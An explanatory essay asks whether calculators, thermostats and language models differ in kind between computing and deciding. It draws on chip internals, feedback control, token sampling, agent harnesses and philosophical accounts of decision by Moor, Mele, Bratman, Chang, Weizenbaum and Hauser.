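# Computing and deciding: whether calculators, thermostats and language models differ in kind

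## How a calculator, a thermostat and a language model produce their outputs

A pocket calculator computes an answer, and the person holding it decides what to do with that answer. To compute is to produce an output from an input by following a procedure that fixes each step. Philosophers use "decide" in more than one sense. The division between computing and deciding is less clear with language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. They also run on computers and turn inputs into outputs, and some people call them calculators for words. Yet a user can ask one whether to take a job and get back advice with reasons, and a company can connect one to its email and let it send refusals. Is a language model only a larger calculator, or does it do something a calculator does not?

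A thermostat is a useful third case because it is no more sophisticated than a calculator but acts on a room without anyone operating it. The workings of all three devices are fairly well understood at the level that matters for whether they differ in kind, and most of the disagreement is about how to describe them.

### The calculator: 17 × 23

The chip in a cheap calculator may have no circuit for multiplying. *Reversing Sinclair's amazing 1974 calculator hack* reconstructs the program inside the Sinclair Scientific, an early single-chip scientific calculator, from photographs of its chip. The chip multiplies by repeated addition, one digit at a time. To multiply 17 by 23, it can start with the 7 in 17 and add 23 seven times to get 161. It then shifts 23 one place to the left, making 230, and adds that once for the 1 in 17, which brings the total to 391. If the two numbers are swapped,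 the chip gets the same result with five additions instead of eight (17 three times, then 170 twice).

A calculator chip divides by repeated subtraction. For 7 ÷ 3, it subtracts 3 until the remainder is less than 3, counts two subtractions, shifts the remainder of 1 to make 10, and starts again. The chip compares numbers and branches on the result many times in a single calculation. The rule for which branch follows each result is fixed, but the steps can vary with the input.

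The calculator follows a rule that people wrote. Clive Sinclair and the programmer Nigel Searle worked out the methods in a few days and fitted them into 320 instructions. The chip holds these as a pattern of transistors, with a transistor present for each 0 and absent for each 1. Texas Instruments, which made the chip, published the full program of one of its own calculators in a patent, according to *Simulating a TI calculator with crazy 11-bit opcodes*.

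The Sinclair's wrong answers are as repeatable as its correct ones, and anyone who reads its program can find the instruction responsible. The correct value of 10 to the power 1.99996 is just under 100, but the calculator displays 0 because an intermediate product is too small for the chip to hold and the program ends the calculation. For the angle whose cosine is 0.0005, it runs for one minute and 48 seconds and then displays 0, because the program searches in steps of a thousandth of a radian and skips past the correct angle.

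### The thermostat: 20 °C

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 °C. It switches the heater on when the room falls to 19.5 °C and off when the room reaches 20.5 °C. Between those two temperatures it leaves the heater as it was, so at exactly 20 °C the heater is on if the room has been warming and off if it has been cooling. The thermostat's output depends on the temperature and on one stored fact, whether the heater is already on.

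Engineers call the gap between the two switching points hysteresis. *Types of Feedback Control*, a teaching page from the University of Exeter, explains that without this gap, small random fluctuations in the reading would rapidly turn the heater on and off whenever the temperature came near 20.

This is feedback control, which means measuring a quantity, comparing it with a set value and acting to reduce the gap. Unlike the calculator, whose output of 391 has no effect on the 17 or the 23, the thermostat changes its own next input, because turning on the heat warms the air it will measure a minute later. The control is imperfect because a heating element stays hot for a while after the current stops and takes time to warm up again. In the Exeter page's simulation of a small domestic cooker, the temperature swings noticeably further than one would expect from the hysteresis alone.

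Designers can do better than a plain switch. A proportional controller sets the heater's power by the formula

W = P × (T_s − T_o)

where W is the power, T_s the set temperature, T_o the measured temperature and P a constant that the designer picks. Say that P is 500 watts per degree and that the room loses 1,000 watts to the cold outside. The room then settles at 18 °C, two degrees short, because a smaller gap would not call up enough heat to make good the loss. Adding a term that accumulates the error over time removes the shortfall. All of this is arithmetic that a calculator chip could handle. What the thermostat has in addition is a sensor at one end and a heater at the other.

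### The language model: "Should I take the job?"

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character. A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. When a user types "Should I take the job?", software cuts the question into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The network combines these numbers with its parameters to calculate how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.

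Suppose (the figures are invented) that "It" gets 0.40, "That" 0.25, "Congratulations" 0.10 and "Yes" 0.02, with the rest spread thinly over everything else. The program then draws one token at random, with those weights, as if from a very unevenly filled bag. This is sampling. It adds the drawn token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, and so on until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product,

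P(answer) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × p(t₃ | question, t₁, t₂) × …

in which t₁, t₂ and so on are the successive tokens and each factor depends on everything drawn before it. An early draw can matter a good deal. An answer that happens to open with "Yes" will probably go on to supply reasons for accepting, and the same question a minute later may open with "It" and continue "depends".

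The randomness comes entirely from drawing the token. Given the same text and the same parameters, the network computes the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between runs. It does this by multiplying and adding, much as a calculator does, but on a much larger scale. A developer who wants repeatable answers can set the program to always choose the most probable token.

A language model gets its parameters from training, not from rules that someone wrote for each topic. During training, a program gradually adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token across a large body of human writing. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) explains that someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is, in an important sense, asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of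 human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to that question. The model does not look its answers up. Shanahan points out that models sometimes solve reasoning problems that appear nowhere in their training text, which they could not do by pasting fragments of it together.

A model with only this training makes a poor adviser. The most likely continuation of "Should I take the job?" might be "she asked her mother", as in a novel. Shanahan therefore distinguishes the bare model from the assistant that developers build around it. Developers can put a hidden passage before the user's words that introduces a conversation between a person and a knowledgeable assistant, so that a helpful reply becomes the likely continuation. They can also train the model further, often on the judgements of people paid to rate answers. Shanahan gives the example of a divisive politician, Boris Frump. Asked to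 complete "Boris Frump is a", the bare model is as likely to produce high praise as a crude insult. After further training with raters who favour neutral answers, the model produces something like "a well-known politician".

Shanahan describes the result as still a model of the distribution of human text, slightly skewed towards what raters approve of. That was a fair description in early 2023. Developers have since relied more on training that rewards a model for completing tasks, so the skew may no longer be slight, though the model still produces its output one token at a time.

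Many assistants also write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model generates these steps token by token, like the answer, and they become part of the text that later tokens depend on. A few sentences comparing salaries and commuting times can therefore change the probabilities for the advice that follows.

### The same model with tools

The language model described so far only produces text, which affects the world only through a reader. Developers change this by connecting the model to a program, often called a harness, that carries out actions specified in the model's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, such as running a command or searching the web. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a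 tool request, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and what to do with it. If the output is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request.

A user might write, "Compare the offer in my documents folder with my present contract, and reply to the company." On the first pass, the model generates a request to open the offer, and on the next, a request to open the contract. Once it has both texts, it may generate a request to search for the cost of rail tickets. Finally, if the harness includes an email tool, the model generates a request to send a letter. The model has only generated tokens, but a letter has gone out, and the user may have lost the job offer. The harness determines how much can happen without the user's approval. Codex, for instance, gives the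 model instructions on when to ask permission before running a command.

In Codex, the model keeps no memory between passes. The harness resends the whole history each time, and replaces it with a shorter version when it grows too long. This transcript takes the place of the single fact that a thermostat stores. The tool-using model otherwise closely resembles the thermostat, since each acts, takes in the result and acts again. But the thermostat always measures the same quantity, while the model's own output determines what information the harness retrieves next.

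Not every system that gives a language model tools lets the model decide how to use them. *Building effective agents*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own use of tools, and calls a system a workflow if programmers have set the path in advance. In *I think "agent" may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) says that an agent in this engineering sense "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". People had used the term inconsistently, and Willison had earlier collected 211 definitions from others. "Goal" here means little more than a condition for stopping, and it may come from a user or from another model.

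The loop can also include physical actions. In SayCan, a robot system that Shanahan discusses, a language model scores possible actions, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be in carrying out an instruction. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to rate how feasible each action is at that moment, and the robot attempts the action with the best combined score.

Engineers already describe language models as making decisions. Bolin writes that an agent "could decide to make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn", and Anthropic advises developers that they need some trust in a model's "decision-making". The mechanics alone do not show whether such phrases are literally true or convenient shorthand, like saying that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park.

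### Where the devices differ

Four contrasts stand out.

| | Calculator | Thermostat | Language model, text only | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | Numbers and operations | One temperature and one setting | Any text | Any text, including what the tools return |
| Same input, same output? | Yes | Yes, given the heater's present state | Usually not, because of sampling | Usually not, because of sampling |
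| Connection to the world | Through the user | Sensor and heater | Through the user | Files, programs, websites, sometimes a robot |
| Source of the procedure | Designed | Designed | Mostly learned | Learned model in a designed loop |

These contrasts group the devices in different ways. The thermostat and the tool-using model are connected to the world, while the calculator and the text-only model are not. Some of the contrasts also depend on how a device is designed. A calculator with a random-number key gives varying outputs, a language model without sampling gives repeatable ones, and a thermostat can learn a household's habits. Anyone who thinks one of these features separates deciding from computing has to say which one, and classify every device that has it the same way.

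### Kind, degree and three separate questions

Two things differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks altogether, and in degree when both have the property but one has more of it. A floodlight differs from a candle in degree because it gives more light, and from a mirror in kind because a mirror gives no light of its own.

Almost any two objects differ in kind in some respect, so the comparison has to specify a property, which here is deciding. A difference in degree can also produce something new. Water heated from 20 °C to 90 °C only gets hotter, but if it is heated a little further, it boils. So even if a language model is a very large calculator, it could still have properties that ordinary calculators lack.

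We can ask three separate questions about a machine: whether it decides, whether the law or an organisation counts it as the decision-maker, and whether it matters to the people who rely on it that it decides. People often treat these as a single question, but the answers can differ even in ordinary cases. When two football captains toss a coin to settle who kicks off, the result binds them both, though neither supposes that the coin decided anything. An official who signs whatever figure a program prints may count as having decided the case without having thought about it. A builder who relies on a wrong cosine ends up with a crooked roof whether or not the calculator decided anything.

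Willison quotes a 1979 IBM training slide that mixes the questions. According to the slide, a computer can never be held accountable and therefore "must never make a management decision". The premise is about accountability, which is part of the question of who counts as the decision-maker. The conclusion is a rule about what people should hand over to machines. That rule has a purpose only if a computer could make a management decision, or at least do something people would take for one.

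## What deciding is, and how it differs from selecting an output

Whether a computer could make a management decision depends partly on what a decision is, and no definition is generally accepted. In *What is a decision?*, Powell (2026) lists five meanings in current use, from a choice among alternatives to the result of an election or a sports contest. The management scientist Samuel Eilon complained in 1969 that most books on management and decision theory never say what they mean by the word. The definitions differ mainly in what they require besides the selection itself.

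### Moor's narrow and broad senses

The philosopher James Moor, in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), separated two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action, by whatever process. Someone asked to pick any card in a card trick makes a decision in this sense just by taking one. In the broad sense, it means finding the available options, evaluating them and selecting one based on that evaluation, as a checkers player does when weighing the advantages of several moves.

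Even the narrow sense of deciding excludes the calculator. When it displays 391, it has produced a number, not a course of action. A shopkeeper could adopt the rule "order as many boxes as the display shows", but then the rule turns the number into an order, and the calculator works exactly as before.

Moor introduced the distinction to answer the objection that computers make decisions only in the narrow sense, much as people use coins to make them, and never investigate or evaluate anything. He suspected that this objection appeals to people because they picture a computer as a machine for arithmetic. But a computer's electrical activity can be described in other ways too. Programmers often say that a computer "decides" whether two strings of characters match, though Moor allowed that this may be only jargon. To show that a computer could decide in the broad sense, he needed a program that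 did more than compare strings.

### Samuel's checkers program

He chose the checkers program that Arthur Samuel developed at IBM in the 1950s. Checkers, or draughts, is too large a game to play by checking every possibility. Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per nanosecond. His program therefore looks only a few moves ahead and gives each position it reaches a score. The score is a polynomial, here a weighted sum:

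score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures a feature of the board, such as how many more pieces the program has than its opponent, and each w is the weight given to that feature.

In this example, where the position and all the figures are invented, the program has three legal moves and the opponent has two replies to each. The features are the program's advantage in pieces, in control of the centre and in mobility (the number of moves available), counted after the opponent's reply and any captures that follow. Their weights start at 10, 2 and 1, respectively.

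| Move | Reply | Pieces | Centre | Mobility | Score with weights 10, 2, 1 | Score with weights 10, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| A | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −9 | −7 |
| B | 1 | 0 | +2 | +1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −1 | +3 | 1 | 8 |

A good opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so each move is worth only its lower score. With the first set of weights, A is worth −9, B is worth 3 and C is worth 1, so the program plays B, even though A could have led to the best position of all against a careless opponent.

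The program plays many games, sometimes against itself, and adjusts its weights according to which features turn out to matter. It can also swap features with others from a stockpile. Suppose that after several hundred games the weights are 10, 1 and 3. In the same position, A is now worth −7, B 4 and C 6, so the program plays C. According to Moor, Samuel's program began as a poor player and improved until it beat a human champion, though he added that one such win does not establish how good it was.

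Moor called this "a paradigm of decision making". The program identifies the available moves, evaluates them and selects one because of the evaluation. If the lower score for B had been 0 under the first weights, it would have played C. Moor answered the objection that people do not evaluate positions with polynomials by saying that a person could do so, very slowly, and would still be deciding on a move. He did not require the process to be conscious.

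Whether a system decides in the broad sense depends on how it reaches its output, so the output alone cannot settle the question. A second machine could store positions from games that Samuel's program has played, along with the move the program made in each. It would make the same moves in those positions without comparing anything. People use both methods. Powell notes that chess players open with rules of the form "in this position, play this move" and look ahead only later in the game. They decide in the narrow sense while playing a memorised opening and in the broad sense once they start looking ahead.

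The thermostat resembles the machine with the list, because it compares a temperature with two thresholds but never compares heating the room with leaving it cold. A route planner does meet the broad definition, because it finds several routes, estimates the time each would take and selects the quickest. Anyone who thinks a route planner does not decide therefore needs a stricter definition than Moor's.

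Checkers is a convenient example partly because a series of moves either wins or does not. Moor contrasted this clear standard with the fuzzy standards for choosing a career, where there may be no way to classify an option as correct. He thought the difference affects how we judge a decision-maker's competence, but not whether there is a decision. Where standards are fuzzy, the track record is weaker evidence of competence and the reasons offered matter more. His example was MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that recommended antibiotics using more than 200 if-then rules and could show a physician how it had reached a recommendation. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

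### Deciding that and deciding to

Philosophers of action usually use "deciding" to mean forming an intention, which neither of Moor's senses includes. Alfred Mele calls this practical deciding and describes it as a momentary mental act of forming an intention to do something, which settles an open question about what to do. Deliberation may lead up to the act but is not part of it. Not every intention comes from a decision. A person who unlocks the same office door every morning intends to unlock it, but on an ordinary day has no such question to settle.

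Practical deciding, or deciding to do something, differs from deciding that something is so. A mechanic who decides that the brakes are worn has formed a belief, and if she then decides to replace them, she has formed an intention. Someone can believe he ought to do something without intending to do it. For example, he may decide that he ought to take a job and two weeks later still not have decided to take it. The philosopher Harald Ofstad, whom Powell quotes, defined making a decision as judging what one ought to do after deliberating on the alternatives, but on Mele's account, someone who has made that judgment may not yet have decided to do anything.

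People sometimes report a machine's answer to a factual question as though it were a decision to act. Moor imagined a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which 20% of employees have the least seniority. Someone else had decided that there would be layoffs, how large they would be and that they would be based on seniority. Moor used the case to warn against exaggerating a computer's competence.

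Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that an intention adds commitment to a preference. Someone who intends to do something will act when the time comes unless something makes them reconsider, and they tend not to reconsider without good cause. The intention also shapes their later reasoning, because they have to work out how to carry it out and drop any plans that conflict with it. For example, someone who decides in March to start training as a nurse in September stops reading about law schools, works out how to pay the fees and turns down a lease in another town. She might have done none of this if she had only preferred nursing to her other options.

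A checkers program that scores every position afresh has no such commitment. After it plays B, it carries nothing over to its next move. *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, a paper from 2012, draws a similar distinction for software in general and concludes that software agents "choose without deciding". Such an agent must be able to select from a menu of alternatives, but to decide, it must also explicitly maintain intentions and expectations and occupy a role that gives its decisions weight with others. The paper calls deciding an advanced but not inaccessible feature for artificial agents. *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2011) adds that a decision must have as its outcome a lasting representation of what was decided, such as a written resolution. People take decisions to bring about the effects they expect from that outcome, though it may have no effect if nobody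 acts on it.

An engineer could build some of this into a route planner. The program might store its chosen route, keep it unless a change would save at least five minutes, and reject any new stop that would make the driver late. It would then treat the route much as Bratman's planner treats an intention. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) would deny that this is enough to make the stored route an intention. The paper claims that responding to reasons is not a pattern of behaviour that developers can train or code into an algorithm, and that nothing can respond to a practical reason without intentionality, the capacity to have mental states that are about something. Someone who defines an intention by its role in planning would count the stored route as a simple intention.

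### Picking, and options that are hard to compare

People sometimes select an option without having a reason to prefer it to the others. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser discussed such cases in "Picking and Choosing" (1977), where "selecting" is the general term for both picking and choosing. A person chooses when a preference for one option over the others determines the selection, and picks when he is indifferent between the options but would rather have any one of them than none. In the standard example, a shopper who wants soup takes one of several identical cans, although he has no reason to take that can rather than another.

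Picking is a problem for any definition that ties deciding to evaluation. The shopper may have decided, in the broad sense, to buy soup, but evaluation doesn't help him select a can. He can still form an intention to take the one on the left, so picking can count as practical deciding. Programs also face ties. If two checkers moves both score 3, the program can play whichever comes first in its list or draw a random number. The shopper still differs from the program because he is indifferent between the cans, and indifference requires the capacity for preferences, which a coin, for example, lacks.

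Two careers can seem equally good when they are not. Suppose someone cannot say whether teaching or nursing would be better for her. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year for teaching would settle the matter, but often it does not. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this relation between options parity. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* explains that the values behind the options are roughly similar, but there is no precise rate for trading one against another, so the reasons they supply do not settle the choice. On Chang's view, a person can then create a reason for one option by committing herself to it. Chang also thinks there is some reason against tossing a coin in such cases, even when the choice is between Lisbon and Barcelona. The paper rejects the claim that arbitrary picking is always impermissible in these cases.

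Samuel's polynomial cannot represent parity. It gives every position a single number, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. This limit applies to this kind of evaluation, not to computers in general, since a program could keep separate scores for pay, security and interest and report that neither of two careers is better on all of them. The program would still need a way to settle on one. If it used a tie-breaking rule, it would be picking, and Chang would say that a person in the same position can do better than pick.

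### Technical uses of the word

Programmers say that a program makes a decision when it tests a condition and does one thing or another depending on the result. In this sense, a calculator chip dividing 7 by 3 makes a decision after each subtraction, but it selects only the next instruction. This does not support the claim that a calculator decides what anyone should do.

Logicians use "decision procedure" for a method that answers every yes-or-no question of some type correctly in a finite number of steps. For example, you can find out whether a whole number is divisible by 3 by adding its digits and checking whether the sum is divisible by 3. For 391 the sum is 13, so the answer is no. Some types of question have no such procedure. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop. No single program can do this correctly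 for every program.

This result is sometimes taken to show that there are decisions computers cannot make. Moor accepted that description but pointed out that the limit seems to apply to humans too. *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* rejects it, arguing that the so-called undecidability of the halting problem is the lack of a method for effectively making a choice, and that such a choice is a decision only if it is meant to bring something about. On either reading, the theorem leaves open whether a computer can decide to do anything.

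Samuel's checkers program decided on moves in Moor's broad sense, but it was not a decision procedure in the logician's sense for whether a move wins, because it looked only a few moves ahead and could be wrong. Samuel knew of no algorithm that guaranteed at least a draw. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues supplied one in 2007, when they proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

In decision theory, the rational option is the one with the highest expected utility. For an action a,

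EU(a) = Σ p(s | a) × u(a, s)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s, p is the probability of each outcome given the action, and u is how good the result would be for the person. Suppose that staying in a present job is certain to be worth 60, and that a new job has a 0.7 chance of being worth 80 and a 0.3 chance of being worth 20. The new job's expected utility is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, so it comes out slightly ahead. If the chance of success is only 0.6, the figure falls to 56 and staying is better.

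A pocket calculator can do this sum. A person who reads 62 on the display learns which option is best by her own figures, but she can still hesitate, or stay where she is out of fear. The theory identifies the option a rational person would select, but it does not describe the step from that result to an intention.

Powell reports that Ron Howard, a founder of decision analysis, described a decision in 1966 as "an irrevocable allocation of resources", and that a 2015 book added that it must be a choice between two or more alternatives. The word "irrevocable" makes commitment central to the definition and separates deciding from merely thinking about an option. On this definition, a person who has privately resolved to resign has not decided until she does something she cannot take back, such as handing in her notice. Mele would say that she decided when she formed the intention.

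Powell objects that Howard's definition excludes planning. The route that Google Maps proposes may change with the traffic, so it is not irrevocable and would not count as a decision. He objects that David Skinner's definition includes too much. It mentions neither irrevocability nor alternatives, so it would apply to a driver who simply follows the recommended route. Google Maps compares the routes and the driver commits the fuel, but each definition counts only one of these as deciding.

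Powell's own definition is much broader. He treats a decision as primarily a piece of information that the decision-maker controls, whether or not anyone carries it out. A computer can make decisions in this sense, and his list of types of decision includes a language model's identification of the most likely next token. This definition suits his page, which is meant to help people notice everything they could change in a process, but it is too broad to be much help in telling a decision-maker from a device that selects outputs.

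### Deciding and choosing: a distinction credited to Weizenbaum

Two sources attribute another distinction, between deciding and choosing, to Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short account of his 1976 book of that title, deciding is a computational activity that can ultimately be programmed, while choosing is a product of judgment, and the capacity to choose is what makes us human. A 2010 Monoskop post by dusan quotes the same account almost word for word. Neither gives a page number in the book.

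The passages that scholars quote from Weizenbaum's book contrast judgment with calculation instead. In *Judging Computation* (2024), David Berry quotes a remark from page 44 that "judgment" is the wrong word where logic alone produces a decision, since the result would be "nothing more than a determined calculation". Berry takes the remark to be about computers. In it, Weizenbaum uses "decision" for something calculated, which agrees with half of the popular account. But on page 227 he grants that computers can make "judicial decisions" and "psychiatric judgments", though he argues that people ought not to give them such tasks, so he did not reserve even the word "judgment" for humans.

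*Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), a review of the book, also presents its theme as judgment versus calculation and does not mention the distinction between deciding and choosing. Weizenbaum may have drawn that distinction somewhere in the book's 300 pages, but without a page reference, it is safer to treat the familiar wording as a summary of his views than as his definition.

The contrast between judgment and calculation does not simply separate people from machines, because people can make decisions that affect whole countries without exercising judgment. *The Limits of Computation*, also by Berry, quotes a passage in which Weizenbaum borrows Hannah Arendt's charge that a group of policy makers "did not judge; they calculated". The contrast is also hard to apply because, as Angus complained, the book leaves the reader wondering what judgment would consist of.

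One clue in the popular account is that judgment can compare apples and oranges without first turning both into numbers. Angus observed that one can add apples to oranges by counting both as pieces of fruit, but that no formal rule shows when it makes sense to count them that way. The route planner depends on a step of this kind, because it can weigh ten minutes against a £3 toll only after someone has set an exchange rate between time and money. Powell counts setting that rate as a decision in its own right. The planner could calculate a rate from a driver's past trips, but then someone would have to settle that past trips are the right guide.

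The words "decide" and "choose" are of little help in drawing the distinction, because two accounts use them in opposite ways. In the account credited to Weizenbaum, computers decide and only people choose. In *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, software agents choose but do not, as a rule, decide. The two accounts may not disagree about any machine, since both distinguish selecting among options, which computers can do, from something more demanding.

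### Seven cases

The table applies each definition to the same seven cases. In the career case, someone has compared several options and then accepted a place on a training course. "Arguable" means the answer depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

| Definition | Coin | Calculator | Thermostat | Route planner | Checkers program | Person picking a card | Person choosing a career |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
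| Narrow sense: a course of action is selected | Arguable | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Broad sense: selected by evaluating options | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Practical deciding: an intention settles what to do | No | No | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing, as opposed to picking | No | No | No | Arguable | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Branch in a program | No | Yes | Yes, if digital | Yes | Yes | No | No |
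| Decision procedure in logic | No | For some questions | For one question | For some questions | Not for who wins | No | No |
| Finding the highest expected utility | No | Only the arithmetic | No | If it weighs probabilities | No | No, all cards tie | Sometimes |
| Irrevocable allocation of resources | No | No | Arguable | No | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Information under the decision-maker's control | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
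| Lasting outcome, issued in a role | No | No | No | No | No | No | Arguable |
| Calculation, as opposed to judgment | No | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Whether a coin decides in the narrow sense is arguable, because a toss produces a selection, but only after people have agreed what heads and tails stand for. The checkers program scores each move by the opponent's best reply, without weighing replies by their probability, so it does not maximise expected utility. Whether it chooses or only picks depends on whether its scores count as preferences.

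The thermostat and the route planner get opposite results in two of the rows. The planner evaluates options but commits no resources, so it decides in Moor's broad sense but not in Howard's. The thermostat evaluates nothing, but it switches between two alternatives and burns fuel that can't be recovered, so it has some claim to decide in Howard's sense and none in Moor's broad sense. Calling one a better decision-maker than the other assumes an answer to whether comparing options or committing resources matters more.

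The checkers program and the person picking a card also rank differently under different definitions. The program does far more of what we normally call weighing up, while the person may take a card without thinking. Yet the person has clearly settled what to do, and it is open to dispute whether the program has settled anything or only produced a move. These definitions therefore do not form a single scale from less deciding to more.

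Practical deciding comes closest to separating the people in the table from the machines. Its definition requires an intention and an open question about what to do, but doesn't mention brains or biology. The "no" for a thermostat and the "arguable" for a checkers program therefore depend on a further view about whether a machine's internal states can amount to intentions.

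## Whether a calculator calculates, and whether anything that computes can decide

People who doubt that a machine's internal states could amount to intentions often doubt that a machine has any mental abilities at all. The pocket calculator is an awkward case for them. Almost everyone says that it adds and multiplies, and when a person adds or multiplies, we call that thinking. Hauser and Rapaport (2005), in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, debate an argument that the philosopher Larry Hauser built on this everyday way of talking and first presented in 1991. He calls his calculator Cal:

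1. Calculating is thinking.
2. Cal calculates.
3. Therefore, Cal thinks.

Hauser uses "thinking" to mean having at least some mental properties, such as seeing, believing or wanting, and "calculating" to mean doing arithmetic. The first premise is that whatever calculates thinks. He doesn't claim that whatever thinks calculates, since his cat knows where her food bowl is but can't add.

The conclusion follows if the words keep the same meaning throughout. An opponent can therefore try to show that "calculates" means one thing for people and another for Cal, because Cal lacks something that real calculation needs. Hauser considers four things it might lack. He argues that any requirement must apply to people as well as machines, and that we should reject it if it implies that people don't think or that we could never tell whether they do.

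### Four things Cal might lack

The obvious objection is that a calculator isn't conscious, so it doesn't really calculate. Hauser replies that nobody can observe another person's consciousness. If we relied on consciousness to tell what thinks from what doesn't, each of us should seriously doubt that other people think, and we don't. This reply works against using consciousness as a test for thinking, but it is weaker against the view that consciousness is part of what thinking is, because a requirement can be correct even if it is hard to check.

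Critics also object that computers have no will and can only do what people tell them. Hauser asks how we know that people are different. If the evidence is that each of us feels free, it is as private as consciousness. Otherwise, it would have to come from a philosophical theory of free will, and he is much surer that people have beliefs and desires than of any such theory.

He has more trouble with the objection from intentionality. When Cal displays 391, the digits stand for a number to the person reading them, but it is unclear whether they stand for anything to Cal. In "Machines and the Mental" (1985), the philosopher Fred Dretske held that to understand what a system does with symbols, we need to know what they mean to the system as well as what meaning we can assign to them. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), Dretske argued that computers don't deal with numerical information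 in the true sense, because symbols are information only if they have some relevance for whatever manipulates them.

In Hauser's account, the 1985 paper objects that a computer's symbols have no causal connection to the things they stand for. The sight and sound of dogs can prompt a person's thoughts about dogs. A computer can store the fact that dogs are animals as a line of code, but dogs have no such effect on it. Hauser likes this version of the objection because other people can observe whether the connection is there, but he thinks it rules out too much. Someone blind from birth can know that fire engines are red, and most of the words in Helen Keller's books surely meant something to her, although she could neither see nor hear.

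Numbers are an even harder case for Dretske, because nobody can see or touch the number two. He could ask at most that a system be able to apply numerals to things by counting them. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the carries in a sum, and Hauser suggests that Cal would do the same with key presses or repetitions of a loop. His commentator, the computer scientist William Rapaport, objects that a pocket calculator can't count either of these. But a chip that divides by repeated subtraction does count repetitions of a loop, because it gets each digit of its answer by counting subtractions. Dretske would still dispute that the count means anything to the chip.

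Dietrich's *Computationalism* (1990) gives a different example of a symbol that means something to a machine. To work out x + 1, a program has to look up what x stands for. If it finds 6, it treats x as standing for 6, whatever the programmer takes x to mean. It couldn't finish the sum otherwise. Dietrich grants that the machine is not conscious of this meaning, and that x stands for another expression inside the machine, not for the number six. The example shows that computers do more than manipulate symbols by their shape, but it does not supply the link to the outside world that Dretske asked for.

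That leaves unity, the idea that one isolated ability is too little to count as thinking. Cal can only do arithmetic, while a mind has many connected abilities. But Hauser imagines a laptop that runs Cal's exact procedure. It would be odd to say that the laptop calculates and Cal doesn't, just because the laptop can also do other things. Cal's procedure also doesn't have to be the one people normally use. It is enough that a person could follow it and would be calculating if she did. Anyone who works through the Sinclair's steps for 17 × 23 on paper is multiplying.

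### One sense of "thinking" or two

Rapaport accepts Hauser's argument on one reading and rejects it on another. In a weak sense, something thinks if it has at least one mental ability. Rapaport grants that Cal thinks in this sense but finds that unexciting. In a strong sense, something thinks only if it has all or most mental abilities, roughly enough to pass the Turing test by conversing as a person would. Being able to do arithmetic is neither necessary nor sufficient for thinking in this sense, so the first premise is false on this reading. Rapaport adds that Cal doesn't know what adding is, can't set its own problems and can't interpret its own results.

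Hauser answers that the conclusion can't be trivial, because Dretske, Searle and Descartes all deny that a calculator has even one mental ability. He also points out that a standard as high as the Turing test would exclude cats and chimpanzees. And he doubts that "thinking" has two senses. Lake Michigan contains far more water than a glass does, but both contain water in the same sense.

Hauser is right that a difference in amount doesn't give a word a second meaning. If he is also right about Cal, a calculator and a person differ only in degree as thinkers. But something can have one mental ability and completely lack another. Hauser's dictionary lists 14 activities under "think", including deciding. Cal could think because it calculates and still be unable to decide, just as Hauser's cat thinks without being able to calculate.

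### Is it arithmetic without an observer?

Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, gives a reason to doubt Hauser's second premise. He argues that a calculator calculates only relative to the people who use it. When someone adds 2 and 2 in her head, she is adding whether or not anyone else interprets what she does. The changes in a calculator's electrical states amount to addition only because people read them that way. Searle compares the calculator's addition to money. A ten-pound note has a certain mass whatever anyone thinks, but it is money only because people treat it as money.

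His example is a rock falling off a cliff. The distance it falls is

s = ½gt²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. Someone with a stopwatch can use the rock to find the height of the cliff. If the fall takes 3 seconds, the cliff is about ½ × 9.8 × 3² = 44 metres high. The rock now serves as a simple computer, yet it falls exactly as it would have fallen with nobody there.

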